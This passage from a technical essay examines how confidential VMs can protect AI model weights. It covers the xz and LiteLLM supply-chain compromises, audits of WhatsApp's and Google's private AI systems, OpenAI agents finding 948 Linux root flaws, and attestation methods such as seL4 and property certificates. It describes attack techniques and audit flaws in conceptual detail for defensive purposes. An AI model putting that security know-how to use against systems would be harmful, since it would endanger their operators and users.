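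Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor because SSH logins on a development version of Debian were using too much processor time. A failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The attackers had noticed these errors too, and tried to get rid of them in version 5.6.1. By the time Freund found the backdoor, it had spread mainly to pre-release versions of distributions. Canonical delayed the beta of Ubuntu 24.04 by a week to rebuild its packages.

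A VM image built from those archives would have passed measurement. The distribution would have compiled the library with the backdoor, somebody would have computed the reference value from the result, and every VM that loaded the image would have matched that value. The project's signature would not have helped either. In the discussion after Freund's report, Anthony Liguori pointed out that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key.

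The result of a reproducible rebuild would have depended on which source the rebuilder used. A rebuild from the same archive, in the same packaging environment, should have produced a library identical to the released one, because the script would have run the same checks and added the same code. The rebuilder should have got a clean library from the repository, and it would not have matched the released one. But release archives often contain generated build files that aren't in the repository, so a mismatch can have an innocent explanation. Somebody would have had to investigate it and recognize one obfuscated line in a long script as hostile.

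In a confidential VM, the backdoor would have been dangerous only if the VM ran an affected SSH server that the attacker could reach. An inference image has little need for an SSH server, and without one the library would have been present but probably harmless.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library and gateway that developers use to connect their software to AI models. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) traces a compromise of its releases to May 2026, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company took the file down but didn't revoke the key, and in October an attacker used it to get into the tool and take a token that gave control of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories.

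Jensen and Wang count three stolen tokens in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026). Arghire reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit and to approve the malicious code. Requiring a second developer's approval does little to stop someone who holds both developers' tokens.

The attacker then pointed the official release pipeline at a lookalike repository, according to the maintainers' account relayed by Neely in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (2026). On 21 October the pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0 (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, *What we are changing after October 21*, 2026).

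The package was on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, for an hour and 44 minutes, according to the times in Cornelißen's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). Container labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malicious images for almost an hour longer. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. The malware started with every Python program on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM, and collected data including cloud credentials, SSH keys and environment variables. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials could reach.

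Suppose the model owner's build system had fetched "latest" that afternoon and put it in a VM image with a Python inference server. If the owner had computed the reference value from that image, every VM that loaded the image would have matched the value. The malware would have started along with the inference server, inside the TEE, and could have read the decryption key if the owner's software kept it in an environment variable.

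The signature would have been valid too, since it came from LiteLLM's own pipeline. A rebuild from the official repository should have produced a different package, because the malicious code came from the lookalike. But an owner would have had to rebuild the package before approving the image, and most users of a Python library never rebuild it. An owner who kept running an image approved the week before would have been safe, because adding the new release to it would have changed the measurement.

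An attack on the same library in March 2026 was easier to distinguish from a normal release. FutureSearch (2026) found that malicious version 1.82.8 had no corresponding release in LiteLLM's repository, and concluded that somebody had apparently uploaded it directly to PyPI. Checking for a matching source release would have exposed it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that this version and one other were available for about 40 minutes, and that LiteLLM suspects the attack came through Trivy, a security scanner in its own pipeline. LiteLLM then hardened its process, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this did not prevent the October attack.

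### A malicious variant presented as a security update

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe an attack in which the provider itself targets one user, whereas the earlier outsiders and impostors gave everyone the same bad release. A service provider or cloud company, perhaps coerced by a local authority, wants to eavesdrop on that user. It sends the user's requests to a TEE running a variant of the service that silently forwards the user's input to a third party. The provider signs the variant and presents it as a legitimate security update, and the TEE attests to it correctly. The user would find this hard to detect because the answers don't change.

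Governments have asked for something similar. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into one iPhone by writing and signing software that removed the phone's protections against passcode guessing. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way.

The maker of the model owner's driver or inference server could send the owner such a variant. The maker would announce a serious flaw and supply a patched version with a valid signature and a new reference value. The owner can have good reason to approve an urgent update within hours, as with the Linux TCP flaw, and a coerced maker can take advantage of this. If the maker also sends the owner the variant's source code, even a reproducible rebuild will match.

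The owner's best chance is to check whether everyone else received the same version. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose a public, append-only record of all code released for confidential services. If an owner rejects any code that isn't in the record, the maker has to enter the variant there, where others can see it. A maker that doesn't want to obey a secret order can also argue that complying would leave a public entry.

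### Whether a permanent trace deters backdoors

Publication may deter backdoors even if nobody reads the code before it runs. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues argue that a signed public entry gives an auditor lasting evidence against whoever issued it. If a company with a reputation to lose published a backdoor, it would risk being caught for as long as the record exists.

They point to certificate transparency, the public logging of the certificates that identify websites. Its logs hold more than 10 billion certificates, and browsers and operating systems have stopped trusting some of the companies that broke the rules for issuing them. But bad certificates are easier to recognize than bad code. A website's owner can search the logs for the site's name and find a certificate they never requested. Somebody has to read and understand the changes in a new driver to find a backdoor in it.

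Deterrence therefore depends on the chance that someone examines the code, multiplied by the chance that they recognize the backdoor. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a competent auditor examines a particular update, and a 25% chance that they recognize the backdoor if they do. The chance of exposure is then 5% a year, or about 40% over ten years if the years are independent, which is a good reason to keep the record permanently. If nobody ever examines the update, the chance stays at zero. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect only a limited number of organizations to perform audits, because audits take substantial resources, and they describe understanding what code does as fundamentally hard.

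Even a 40% chance of exposure may not deter someone who wants to steal one set of weights, since the theft could take only an afternoon. A coerced provider may fear the authority coercing it more than an auditor. The signed evidence can also point to the wrong party. In October it would have pointed to LiteLLM's own pipeline, and an investigator would have needed other records to trace the attack to stolen tokens. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* proposes signed certificates that link each review to its reviewer, but leaves how to enforce accountability to future work.

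The attackers behind the xz backdoor went ahead even though they left a public trace. The repository recorded when they added the two test files and under which account, and anyone could download the archives containing the altered script. This evidence helped investigators reconstruct the attack afterwards, but Freund started looking because his logins had become half a second slower.

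## How much of the measured code gets reviewed

Freund found the xz backdoor by accident. A model owner doesn't want to depend on that kind of luck, so they want to know how much of the measured software someone has deliberately reviewed. Until recently, no organization could realistically have read all of Linux carefully. AI tools are quickly changing that, and they are also showing how much earlier reviewers missed.

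### What a review verdict means

A review verdict records which people or tools examined the code, which version they examined, the scope of the review, how much time it took, and what they found. People tend to shorten this to "audited", which leaves out most of what the owner needs.

The security company NCC Group has reviewed several of Google's confidential computing products. In 2022 it examined Confidential Space, which runs customers' containers in attested VMs, and Google supplied container images and source code for various components. *Public Report* (Gazdag, 2022) states that the team found no vulnerabilities in the in-scope components "during the allotted testing time". NCC Group reviewed the product again in 2025, after Google had added support for Intel TDX. The testers then worked from documentation and mainly probed the running system, according to NCC Group's *Public Report*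 on that review. For a review of encrypted cloud disks, NCC Group (2024) read architecture documents but no source code, and left some details out of the report at Google's request.

All of these are legitimate reviews, but an owner who hears only that NCC Group audited a product can't tell whether anybody read its code. The scope determines whether a review covered the property the owner needs, and the reviewers' time and skill affect how likely their verdict is to be right.

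### Reading Linux once

Suppose one person reads all 40 million lines of Linux at 300 lines an hour, for 1,800 hours a year.

```
40,000,000 lines / 300 lines per hour  = 133,333 hours
133,333 hours / 1,800 hours per year   = 74 years
```

Published studies suggest that 300 lines an hour is, if anything, too fast. SmartBear, which sells code review software, studied 2,500 reviews at Cisco in 2006. Reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects than average in 87% of cases. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), using data from programmers' training exercises, support a limit of 200 lines an hour, at which reading Linux once would take 111 years.

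The reviewers in Kemerer and Paulk's data found only a little more than half of the defects in code, even when they read 200 lines an hour or less. Those defects were ordinary mistakes in small programs, and were probably easier to find than a timing error between two processors or a deliberate backdoor. Few people can read code attentively for eight hours a day, and at three hours a day the review would take nearly 200 years instead of 74.

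| Code | Lines | One reading at 300 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Linux source tree | 40 million | 74 person-years |
| Linux without its drivers | 12 million | 22 person-years |
| Asterinas, the Rust kernel | 100,000 | 333 hours |
| The "unsafe" framework in Asterinas | 14,000 | 47 hours |
| seL4 at the time of its proof | 8,700 | 29 hours |

To finish reading the code before the next release, nine or ten weeks later, a team would need about 400 full-time readers. They would then have to start again or read only the changes. If a release adds or rewrites half a million lines, five people could keep up with the changes. Many companies could afford that, but a change that is harmless by itself can be dangerous in combination with unchanged code, as a change in PyTorch was for vLLM.

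Linux maintainers normally look at patches before merging them, but they mostly check that a change works and fits in with the rest of the kernel, and have traditionally not worried about a hostile host. Intel's engineers selected the code that such a host can reach and reviewed that. This saves a great deal of time, but a reviewer misses whatever the selection leaves out.

### Audits of attested services and platforms

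The published audit closest to the model owner's case covers Private Processing, the system WhatsApp uses for AI features such as message summaries. It runs a language model in confidential VMs, using AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, designed it so that Meta can't read the messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) lists, as one of the system's requirements, that users and outside researchers can audit its behavior.

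Meta hired two companies to review WhatsApp's Private Processing. NCC Group began work in late January 2025, according to its *Public Report* (2025), and spent 115 person-days on the review, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. That time was divided among specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI. Trail of Bits' six consultants, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), reported 12 weeks of effort and 28 issues, eight of high severity, in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*.

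At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer could read 276,000 lines in 115 eight-hour days and 144,000 in twelve 40-hour weeks. The total, 420,000 lines, is about 1% of the size of Linux, and both teams also had a design to study and tests to run. Neither team can have read much of a guest kernel, and NVIDIA's closed firmware would have been even harder to review.

They found a lot anyway. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that would have defeated the system's purpose:

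- The VM read some of its configuration after the measurement. An operator could use this to set `LD_PRELOAD`, a Linux setting that makes programs load a library of the operator's choice first, and so run their own code inside a VM with the expected measurement.
- The attestation didn't cover the ACPI tables, the same channel that BadAML exploits. A hostile hypervisor could use them to present a fake device with direct access to memory.
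- The check for up-to-date firmware relied on the version that the firmware reported about itself, instead of the version in AMD's certificate.
- Clients didn't contribute a fresh random number. Somebody who once stole a VM's connection key could therefore keep replaying the old report and impersonate the VM indefinitely.

The first two are the most relevant here because they don't require a mistake by the verifier. Before Meta fixed them, a client could have checked everything correctly, got a true match and still sent messages to a VM whose operator could read them. Trail of Bits says Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model, and advises other developers to measure critical data and validate anything they can't measure.

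heise online's *Writing Help* adds NCC Group's 21 findings to Trail of Bits' 28 and gets 49. Two reviews of the same system can also give a rough idea of what both missed. Suppose that seven of the findings had been the same. NCC Group would then have found a quarter of what Trail of Bits found. If it also found a quarter of everything there was to find, its 21 findings would imply a total of 84. The teams would have found 42 between them and missed the other 42.

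The seven is invented, and the method assumes that both teams searched the same code and that every flaw was equally easy to find. Two teams tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate of what they missed too low, while differences in scope raise it. Still, a customer who pays for two audits should ask how much the findings overlap, because a small overlap between audits of the same scope suggests that both teams missed many flaws.

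NCC Group notes that Cloudflare keeps a public log of the signed images for Private Processing, which helps outsiders check that a VM runs something Meta has published. But the auditors first examined the system before its flaws were fixed, so the corrected images differ from the ones they first saw. Trail of Bits later reviewed the fixes, though that review ended in August 2025 and can't cover what Meta has changed since.

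Google's Private AI Compute is a similar service that runs Gemini models on Google's own chips. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on a review of it between April and September 2025, according to NCC Group (2025). They spent 20 on an encryption library and the attestation between two parts of the system. Another 44 went to reviewing the relay that hides users' addresses, the transparency log and a network configuration, and to reading the front-end server's source code. Writing the public report took 15, which leaves 21 for the overall architecture.

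OffSeq's *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* reports that the team found that the timing of traffic through the relay could in theory reveal who a user was, though the volume of other users' traffic makes this hard. The team also found flaws in the attestation that could allow an attacker to disrupt the service or attack the protocol. Google says an external auditor validated "that our system design meets strict privacy and security guidelines", and promises deeper independent verification later. That description is fair as long as readers notice that it refers to the system's design.

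The 2023 audit of Amazon's Nitro was also a design review. NCC Group compared the architecture with a list of Amazon's claims, such as that no Amazon employee has a way to read a customer's memory, and found no design gap that would undermine them.

Google's security engineers examined Intel's TDX more deeply. They spent nine months on version 1.0 with Intel's cooperation, considered 81 possible lines of attack and in 2023 reported ten confirmed security flaws. Intel fixed the flaws before the product's general release, but the review doesn't cover features Intel added later, including live migration, which moves a running VM between servers. TDX evidence identifies the version of Intel's module on a machine, so an owner can at least tell whether the reviewers examined that version.

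Apple took a different approach with Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests from iPhones. In 2024 it released source code for some components and a virtual environment for studying the software, and offered up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. It also promised to publish the software image of every production build. Researchers can therefore examine what Apple's servers run, which is better than examining a pre-launch version. But a bounty doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the code, and if nobody claims it, outsiders can't tell whether many experts looked and found nothing or hardly anyone looked.

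### OpenAI's search of the kernel

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI described a much larger review, in which its agents searched Linux for local privilege escalation flaws. These flaws let someone with an ordinary account on a machine become root, the administrator who can do anything. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one run found 948 such flaws and generated a patch for each, at a cost of $1.2 million in API fees. The model was GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected defenders on 5 November.

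*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes the stages, and *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives most of the counts.

1. Scout agents went through the source code and chose the parts most worth auditing, reportedly about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel.
2. Analyst agents read those parts and flagged suspicious logic. This produced 2,308 possible flaws.
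3. Triage agents started isolated virtual machines and tried to trigger each flaw. They reproduced 1,724.
4. Exploit agents tried to turn the flaws into attacks. They produced 1,169 working exploits, as well as 291 demonstrations that leaked information. After sorting out variants of the same flaw, OpenAI counted 948 distinct ways to become root.
5. Agents drafted patches, which people reviewed.

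The third stage makes the result unusually solid, because a crash in a test machine is much better evidence than a reviewer's suspicion. About a quarter of the candidates dropped out at this stage. The test machines ran a standard Linux distribution with its usual protections on. These included KASLR, which hides where the kernel is in memory, and SMEP, which stops the kernel from executing code in ordinary programs' memory. OpenAI also examined a sample of 166 exploits closely and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted.

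An attacker can use the 948 flaws only from inside the VM, so the model owner shouldn't count them as 948 ways to steal the weights. They matter mainly to an owner who relies on the kernel to separate programs from each other. OpenAI counted only flaws that raise a local user's privileges, so the owner can't tell from the result how many flaws a hostile host could reach, or whether the kernel contains a backdoor of some other kind.

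Radar Digital puts the average cost per flaw at $1,279, including every stage from discovery to patch. For years, Google has paid outside researchers tens of thousands of dollars for a single working kernel exploit. A reward isn't the same as a cost, but the gap between the amounts is large enough to be meaningful.

The saving per line is less clear. If the agents covered 2.8 million lines, people reading the same code once at 300 lines an hour would need 5.2 person-years. At $200,000 a year, that is about $1 million, almost as much as OpenAI spent. But the human readers would produce a list of untested suspicions, while OpenAI got working exploits and draft patches in ten days.

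### How much a clean result is worth

OpenAI had done a similar run in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 166 exploitable flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. GPT-6 Cyber found more than five times as many, even though Linux developers had had three more months to fix flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) says both runs used the same research harness (the software that directs the model's work).

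If somebody had fixed all 166 flaws in July, they could truthfully have said that the best available reviewer could find no more, but hundreds of exploitable flaws would presumably have remained in the kernel.

How far a clean result should reassure the owner depends on the chance that the reviewer would have found a flaw if there was one. If *p* is the probability of a flaw before the review, and *d* is the reviewer's chance of detecting it, then

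```
probability of a flaw after a clean result = p(1 - d) / (1 - pd)
```

Suppose a component has a 50% chance of containing a certain kind of flaw. If the reviewer detects nine in ten such flaws, a clean result lowers the probability to 9%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have found roughly one in six of the flaws the two runs exposed, assuming most of them were already there. At that rate, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 45%. The real detection rate was probably lower, because GPT-6 Cyber must have missed some flaws too.

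Even one model can give different answers about the same code. Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model on part of Linux's file-sharing server, where he had already found a flaw (*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, 2025). He gave it about 3,300 lines of relevant code 100 times. It found the flaw in 8 runs and concluded that there was no bug in 66. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none.

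A reviewer who ran o3 once and got a clean answer would have learned very little. With an 8% chance per run, a 95% chance of finding the flaw takes 36 independent runs. When Heelan gave the model about 12,000 lines at once, it found the known flaw only once in 100 runs, so the same 95% chance would take nearly 300. But in the output of those runs he also found a flaw he hadn't known about, which became CVE-2025-37899.

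Less than a year later, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported several remotely exploitable memory errors in Linux. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, he had never found one before and called it "very, very, very hard to do". He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with very little special preparation.

The oldest of the flaws dated from 2003 and was in the server for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. An NFS client can lock a file and give the lock's owner a name of up to 1,024 bytes. If a second client asks for the same lock, the server refuses and includes the name in its reply. It also copies the reply into a 112-byte space. With a long enough name, the copy runs 944 bytes past the end and overwrites other kernel memory.

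A confidential VM for inference has no reason to run an NFS server, so this flaw probably wouldn't endanger the weights. But it shows that the age and popularity of code can be weak evidence that it is trustworthy. Anyone could read this code for 23 years, and a great many professionals had reason to. An owner who approved a kernel in 2020 because so many people had looked at it would have approved the flaw too.

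Stronger models also change which known flaws look urgent. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice. On the same task, Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. A security team that used Opus 4.6 to decide which flaws were urgent could reasonably have ranked most of them low, and would have had to revise that ranking within about a month.

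Cheap review helps the owner, but a clean result goes out of date when a better reviewer appears, even if the code hasn't changed. An owner whose weights are worth $200 million can easily justify spending $1.2 million to search its own image and doing so again with each new generation of models. For weights worth $1 million, that spending makes no sense, so the owner has to rely on searches that others pay for.

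Attackers can pay for reviews too. OpenAI restricts access to GPT-6 Cyber, but other companies' models can do comparable work. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, including Linux. At OpenAI's average cost, ten kernel exploits come to less than $13,000.

### The people who merge the fixes

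A flaw that a reviewer finds stays in the owner's kernel until somebody fixes it. According to Radar Digital, at the end of OpenAI's ten-day run, Linux developers had merged fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, were preparing fixes for another 43, and were discussing 299 in public. If these groups don't overlap, more than half of the flaws had not even reached public discussion. Some of the 61 fixes came from developers who had found the same flaws independently.

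Sixty-one fixes in ten days is fast for most software projects, but finding flaws has become much easier to speed up than fixing them. OpenAI can run more agents, whereas a part of the kernel may have only one or two maintainers who understand it well enough to judge a patch. If checking each of the 948 patches takes two hours, the work would take about one person-year, and it falls on people who already had full-time jobs.

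The checking is necessary because a plausible patch can be wrong, or can hide the symptom and leave the flaw in place. Reports can be wrong too. OpenAI had people review its findings before passing them on, according to an Axios article that Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) quotes. Carlini had several hundred more kernel crashes that he hadn't reported, because he hadn't had time to check them and didn't want to send maintainers unverified output. Holding them back spares the maintainers, but it leaves the flaws he has found unfixed.

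On 8 December 2026 Kroah-Hartman posted a slide comparing the year's kernel work with that of 2025, and told maintainers "it's been a rough year". *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (Rupture Brief Tech, 2026) reports that developers accepted 40% more changes than the year before, and fixed three times as many bugs and six times as many security flaws. The slide doesn't define a security fix, and the number of kernel CVEs grew by less, to about 3.7 times the 2025 figure. The slide also doesn't count the hours that maintainers worked. If those hours grew by less than the number of fixes did, each fix got less attention on average, and the owner relies on that attention when approving an update quickly.

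The 299 flaws under public discussion are the hardest for the owner to deal with, because attackers can read the discussion and no released kernel has the fixes yet. An owner with skilled staff could apply the proposed patches early, but its VMs would then run a kernel that no maintainer has accepted, with a measurement that appears on nobody else's list.

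## Linking evidence about quality to a measurement

A review helps the model owner only if it applies to the bytes that the VM has loaded. Reviewers usually examine source code, whereas a measurement identifies a binary. Since 2004, researchers have proposed several ways to link a review to a measurement. With each, the owner relies less on the software's maker but must trust something else.

How much the owner needs such a link depends on what the maker publishes. If the maker publishes the source or the binary, the owner can examine it and compute the reference value. Otherwise, the owner gets only a digest.

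The last case affects part of the owner's VM. *Transparency has value*, a 2025 blog post, reports that all cloud providers put their own virtual firmware into confidential VMs. Amazon publishes the source of its firmware with a reproducible build, but others have offered customers only binaries. A provider can restart a VM with new firmware that it hasn't announced, for instance to fix an urgent flaw. An owner who runs their own verifier then sees an unknown measurement and has to choose between an outage and approving firmware that no outsider has read. The post urges providers to publish the source and measurement of each release well before they deploy it.

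### A trusted runtime that checks behavior

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, traced the weaknesses of hash-based attestation to one cause: the relying party wants to know how software behaves but learns only which binary is running. Patches make the list of possible binaries unmanageable. If users can install any selection of a program's 20 patches, there are 2^20 possible versions, or more than a million.

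Their alternative uses a language runtime, such as the Java Virtual Machine, which runs programs in a portable bytecode. (This kind of virtual machine is unrelated to a confidential VM.) The runtime controls everything the program does, so it can watch the program's messages, inspect its state or analyze its code. A relying party sends a checker for the property it cares about to the runtime, which runs the checker and signs the result.

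Haldar and colleagues tried this on a file-sharing network modeled on Gnutella, in which computers accepted each other's messages without verifying them. An attacker could falsely announce that a victim's machine had a popular file, flooding the victim with requests. The checker confirmed that each computer announced only its own address and offered only files it had. Sending 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checker. In a second experiment, the runtime tested whether volunteers' computers did arithmetic accurately enough to help search for large prime numbers.

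Unlike a launch measurement, such a check can cover a running program's inputs and state, so it supports the premise that a property still holds under the conditions the code meets at run time. It also accepts any program that behaves correctly, so a harmless rebuild with a new hash would pass. The model owner would want a checker that follows the decrypted weights through the inference server and reports any path to the network. Haldar and colleagues suggested this kind of information flow analysis but left it for future work.

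In exchange, the owner has to trust the runtime, its standard libraries and the operating system, all of which still need ordinary attestation by hash. The prototype had no trusted hardware, so its chain of signatures began with the operating system. This exchange is worthwhile if thousands of programs share one runtime that experts have studied closely. It helps less with the owner's VM, because the kernel and the GPU driver are native machine code, which Haldar and colleagues considered too low-level for this kind of analysis.

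### Certificates for properties

Also in 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, proposed attesting to properties, partly for economic reasons. They feared that film and music companies would use attestation to refuse customers who ran Linux, or that a software vendor would lock documents so a competitor's program couldn't open them. They also pointed out that after a patch, a computer can't read data it had encrypted for one exact configuration.

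They define a property as an aspect of a platform's behavior with respect to some requirement, for example that it strictly separates processes from each other. Ideally, a trusted component would work out a platform's properties from its configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble thought this difficult, if not impossible, in practice, so they gave the job to a trusted third party:

```
property certificate = certifier's signature on (configuration, property)
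```

In one version, an extended TPM checks that the certificate matches the platform's configuration, then signs a statement that names only the property. The relying party learns that the platform has the required property, but not which configuration it runs. After a patch, the certifier can sign a certificate for the new configuration, and the platform can carry over its encrypted data.

This supports the premises about the examination, provided the certifier examined the right property and reached the right verdict. Sadeghi and Stüble left open how a certifier would do that. They also noted that somebody has to revoke a certificate when a new bug undermines the property, and called short expiry dates a simple but unsatisfying solution.

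Chen, Landfermann and colleagues (2006), in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, turned the idea into a complete protocol and proved it secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. The TPM signs a commitment that fixes the platform's configuration without revealing it. The platform then proves to the relying party in zero knowledge that the hidden configuration matches a valid certificate, revealing nothing else about it. It can also prove that the configuration is not on a list of revoked ones. The certifier can stay offline throughout.

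In the paper, as in common practice, certifiers are liable only for intentional misbehavior, not for weaknesses they fail to detect. The model owner worries mainly about undetected weaknesses, so a certificate may transfer much less of the risk than the owner expects.

Two years later, *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) removed the certifier from the protocol. The two parties first agree on a list of configurations that they consider trustworthy. The platform then uses a ring signature, which shows that one member of a group signed but not which one, to prove that its configuration is on the list. Somebody still has to decide what belongs on the list. According to the paper, the parties may be unable to judge this themselves and may have to rely on others.

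For the model owner, this amounts to the usual list of approved code with added privacy for the machine. The privacy could even do harm. If the list contains four driver builds and a researcher discloses a serious flaw in one, an owner who knows only that each VM runs one of the four can't tell from that alone which VMs to shut down, although the 2006 protocol's revocation check would let them find out.

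### Proof-carrying code

An owner can avoid trusting a certifier if the code comes with evidence that a computer can check. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, the producer supplies a program with a formal proof that it satisfies a stated policy. Before running the program, the recipient's computer checks the proof against the program's machine code. An invalid proof fails the check, so the recipient doesn't need to trust the producer, the compiler or anyone who vouches for them. The recipient still has to trust the checker and make sure the policy covers what matters.

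The method establishes properties directly from the binary, which removes the risk that a reviewer read source code that differs from what runs. Sadeghi and Stüble hoped it might eventually make their ideal component possible, but noted that even the companies demanding certain properties couldn't yet specify them formally.

Imamura adds two limits. The recipient needs the code to check the proof, so makers who want to keep their code secret can't use the method. The proof logic also restricts what a producer can prove, typically to properties such as memory safety. A proof of memory safety would have excluded the vLLM flaw that let a malformed prompt write outside its allotted memory, but not necessarily Triton's failure to check whether a client was allowed to register an internal memory area.

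### What seL4's proofs cover

Researchers have proved much stronger properties for the seL4 kernel, including that its C code meets its specification. For some configurations, they have also proved that the compiled binary meets the specification and that the kernel prevents programs from changing or learning each other's data without authorization.

The original proof in *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the boot code and the hardware were correct. An automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output for some types of processor. On those processors, even a compiler altered in the way Thompson described could not add a backdoor to the verified part of the kernel without detection, unless the verification tools had a corresponding fault.

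seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the remaining assumptions. Several would be hard to satisfy in the model owner's VM.

| Assumption | Difficulty in a confidential VM with a GPU |
|---|---|
| The assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct | People have reviewed it carefully, but no proof covers it |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code work correctly | A hostile host supplies much of the input at boot, as BadAML showed |
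| The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts | The host imitates some of the devices that the guest treats as hardware |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or don't misbehave | A GPU is such a device |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | The model leaves out timing, which a host can measure |

The project reports no functional correctness defects in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. Its developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code. This is about the best record of any operating-system kernel, and it suggests that an owner who uses a verified component should focus any further review on the assumptions.

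The method is hard to extend to Linux. The original proof took roughly ten person-years for about 9,000 lines of code. At that pace, the 12 million lines of Linux without its drivers would take more than 13,000 person-years. Proof tools have improved greatly since then, so this figure is more useful as a guide to the size of the task than as an estimate of the effort needed today. Linux also has no complete specification to prove it against.

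### A verified module inside a confidential VM

Developers can also verify one small, important part of a confidential VM. AMD's SEV-SNP divides a VM into four privilege levels, and a security module can run at the highest level while the guest operating system runs at a lower one. *VERISMO* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) presented the first such module with a machine-checked proof. The module manages the VM's private memory and the guest's keys, keeps a register of run-time measurements and, on request, locks the guest kernel's code against changes.

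The proofs show that the module does what its specification requires, that secrets don't influence anything an outsider may see, and that the module preserves the confidentiality and integrity of the VM's memory. The last of these was the hardest to prove, because a hostile hypervisor can interrupt the module and change the state of the hardware at any moment. So Zhou and colleagues first proved that an abstract model of the machine stays secure whatever the hypervisor does, as long as the module follows certain rules. They then proved that the module's code follows those rules.

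The slides for *VeriSMo* (2024) give its size as over 8,000 lines of executable code. A 32-core computer can recheck the proofs in about six minutes, so the developers can run the check after every change. The work also exposed a subtle requirement for keeping memory confidential that AMD's developers had overlooked in their own module, even though they had written it in Rust, a memory-safe language.

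Zhou and colleagues assume that the processor works correctly, leave out physical attacks, and rely on a cryptographic library that others have verified. Their proofs concern the Rust source, so a model owner also has to trust the compiler or find another way to connect the source to the measured binary. The owner would also have needed a modified version of Linux, because the mainstream version at the time didn't support a feature that protects the VM from unexpected interrupts.

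An owner could sensibly add this module to the VM, since it would stop an attacker who took over the guest's kernel from rewriting the measurement register or loading new kernel code after the lock. But the weights are in the guest's memory, and the guest can still share its own pages with the hypervisor. A faulty GPU driver could therefore expose the weights without contradicting anything Zhou and colleagues proved.

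### Signed claims and receipts

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose a public record of claims, which are signed statements about software. Their Code Transparency Service collects these claims without requiring anyone to prove anything about the code. A maker might sign the hash of a new driver, a build service might sign the source it compiled the driver from, and an auditor might sign the results of a review.

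Suppose the model owner accepts only drivers with registered claims. An update would then work as follows.

1. The driver's maker signs a claim containing the new version's hash and sends it to the service.
2. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy. If the claim passes, the service adds it to the ledger and returns a receipt.
3. The cloud provider starts a VM with the new driver and passes on the claim and the receipt.
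4. The owner's verifier checks the VM's evidence as usual. It also checks that the claim contains the measured hash and that both the maker's signature and the receipt are valid.

The receipt is short even if the ledger is huge. The service hashes the claims in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains, which it signs. Anyone can recompute that value from a single claim and the hash paired with it at each step, which takes only about 20 hashes for a ledger with a million claims. If the service shows two people different versions of the ledger, the signed receipts are evidence against it.

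A receipt can also show that a claim was still the newest for that piece of software on a given date. Without such a check, a hostile host can start the weakest version on the list. If the owner requires a receipt no more than a day old, the host can't start a version that the maker replaced last month. The newest version can still have a known flaw, as Ubuntu's kernel did for part of October 2026.

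The registration policy can reject some bad releases before anyone runs them. It might require that a release come from a project's main branch, that a project manager sign it, or that the build take place in a TEE. Such a policy could have blocked LiteLLM's October release, which the pipeline built from a lookalike repository. But the attacker had stolen tokens that gave control of the real repositories, and might have put the malicious code there instead.

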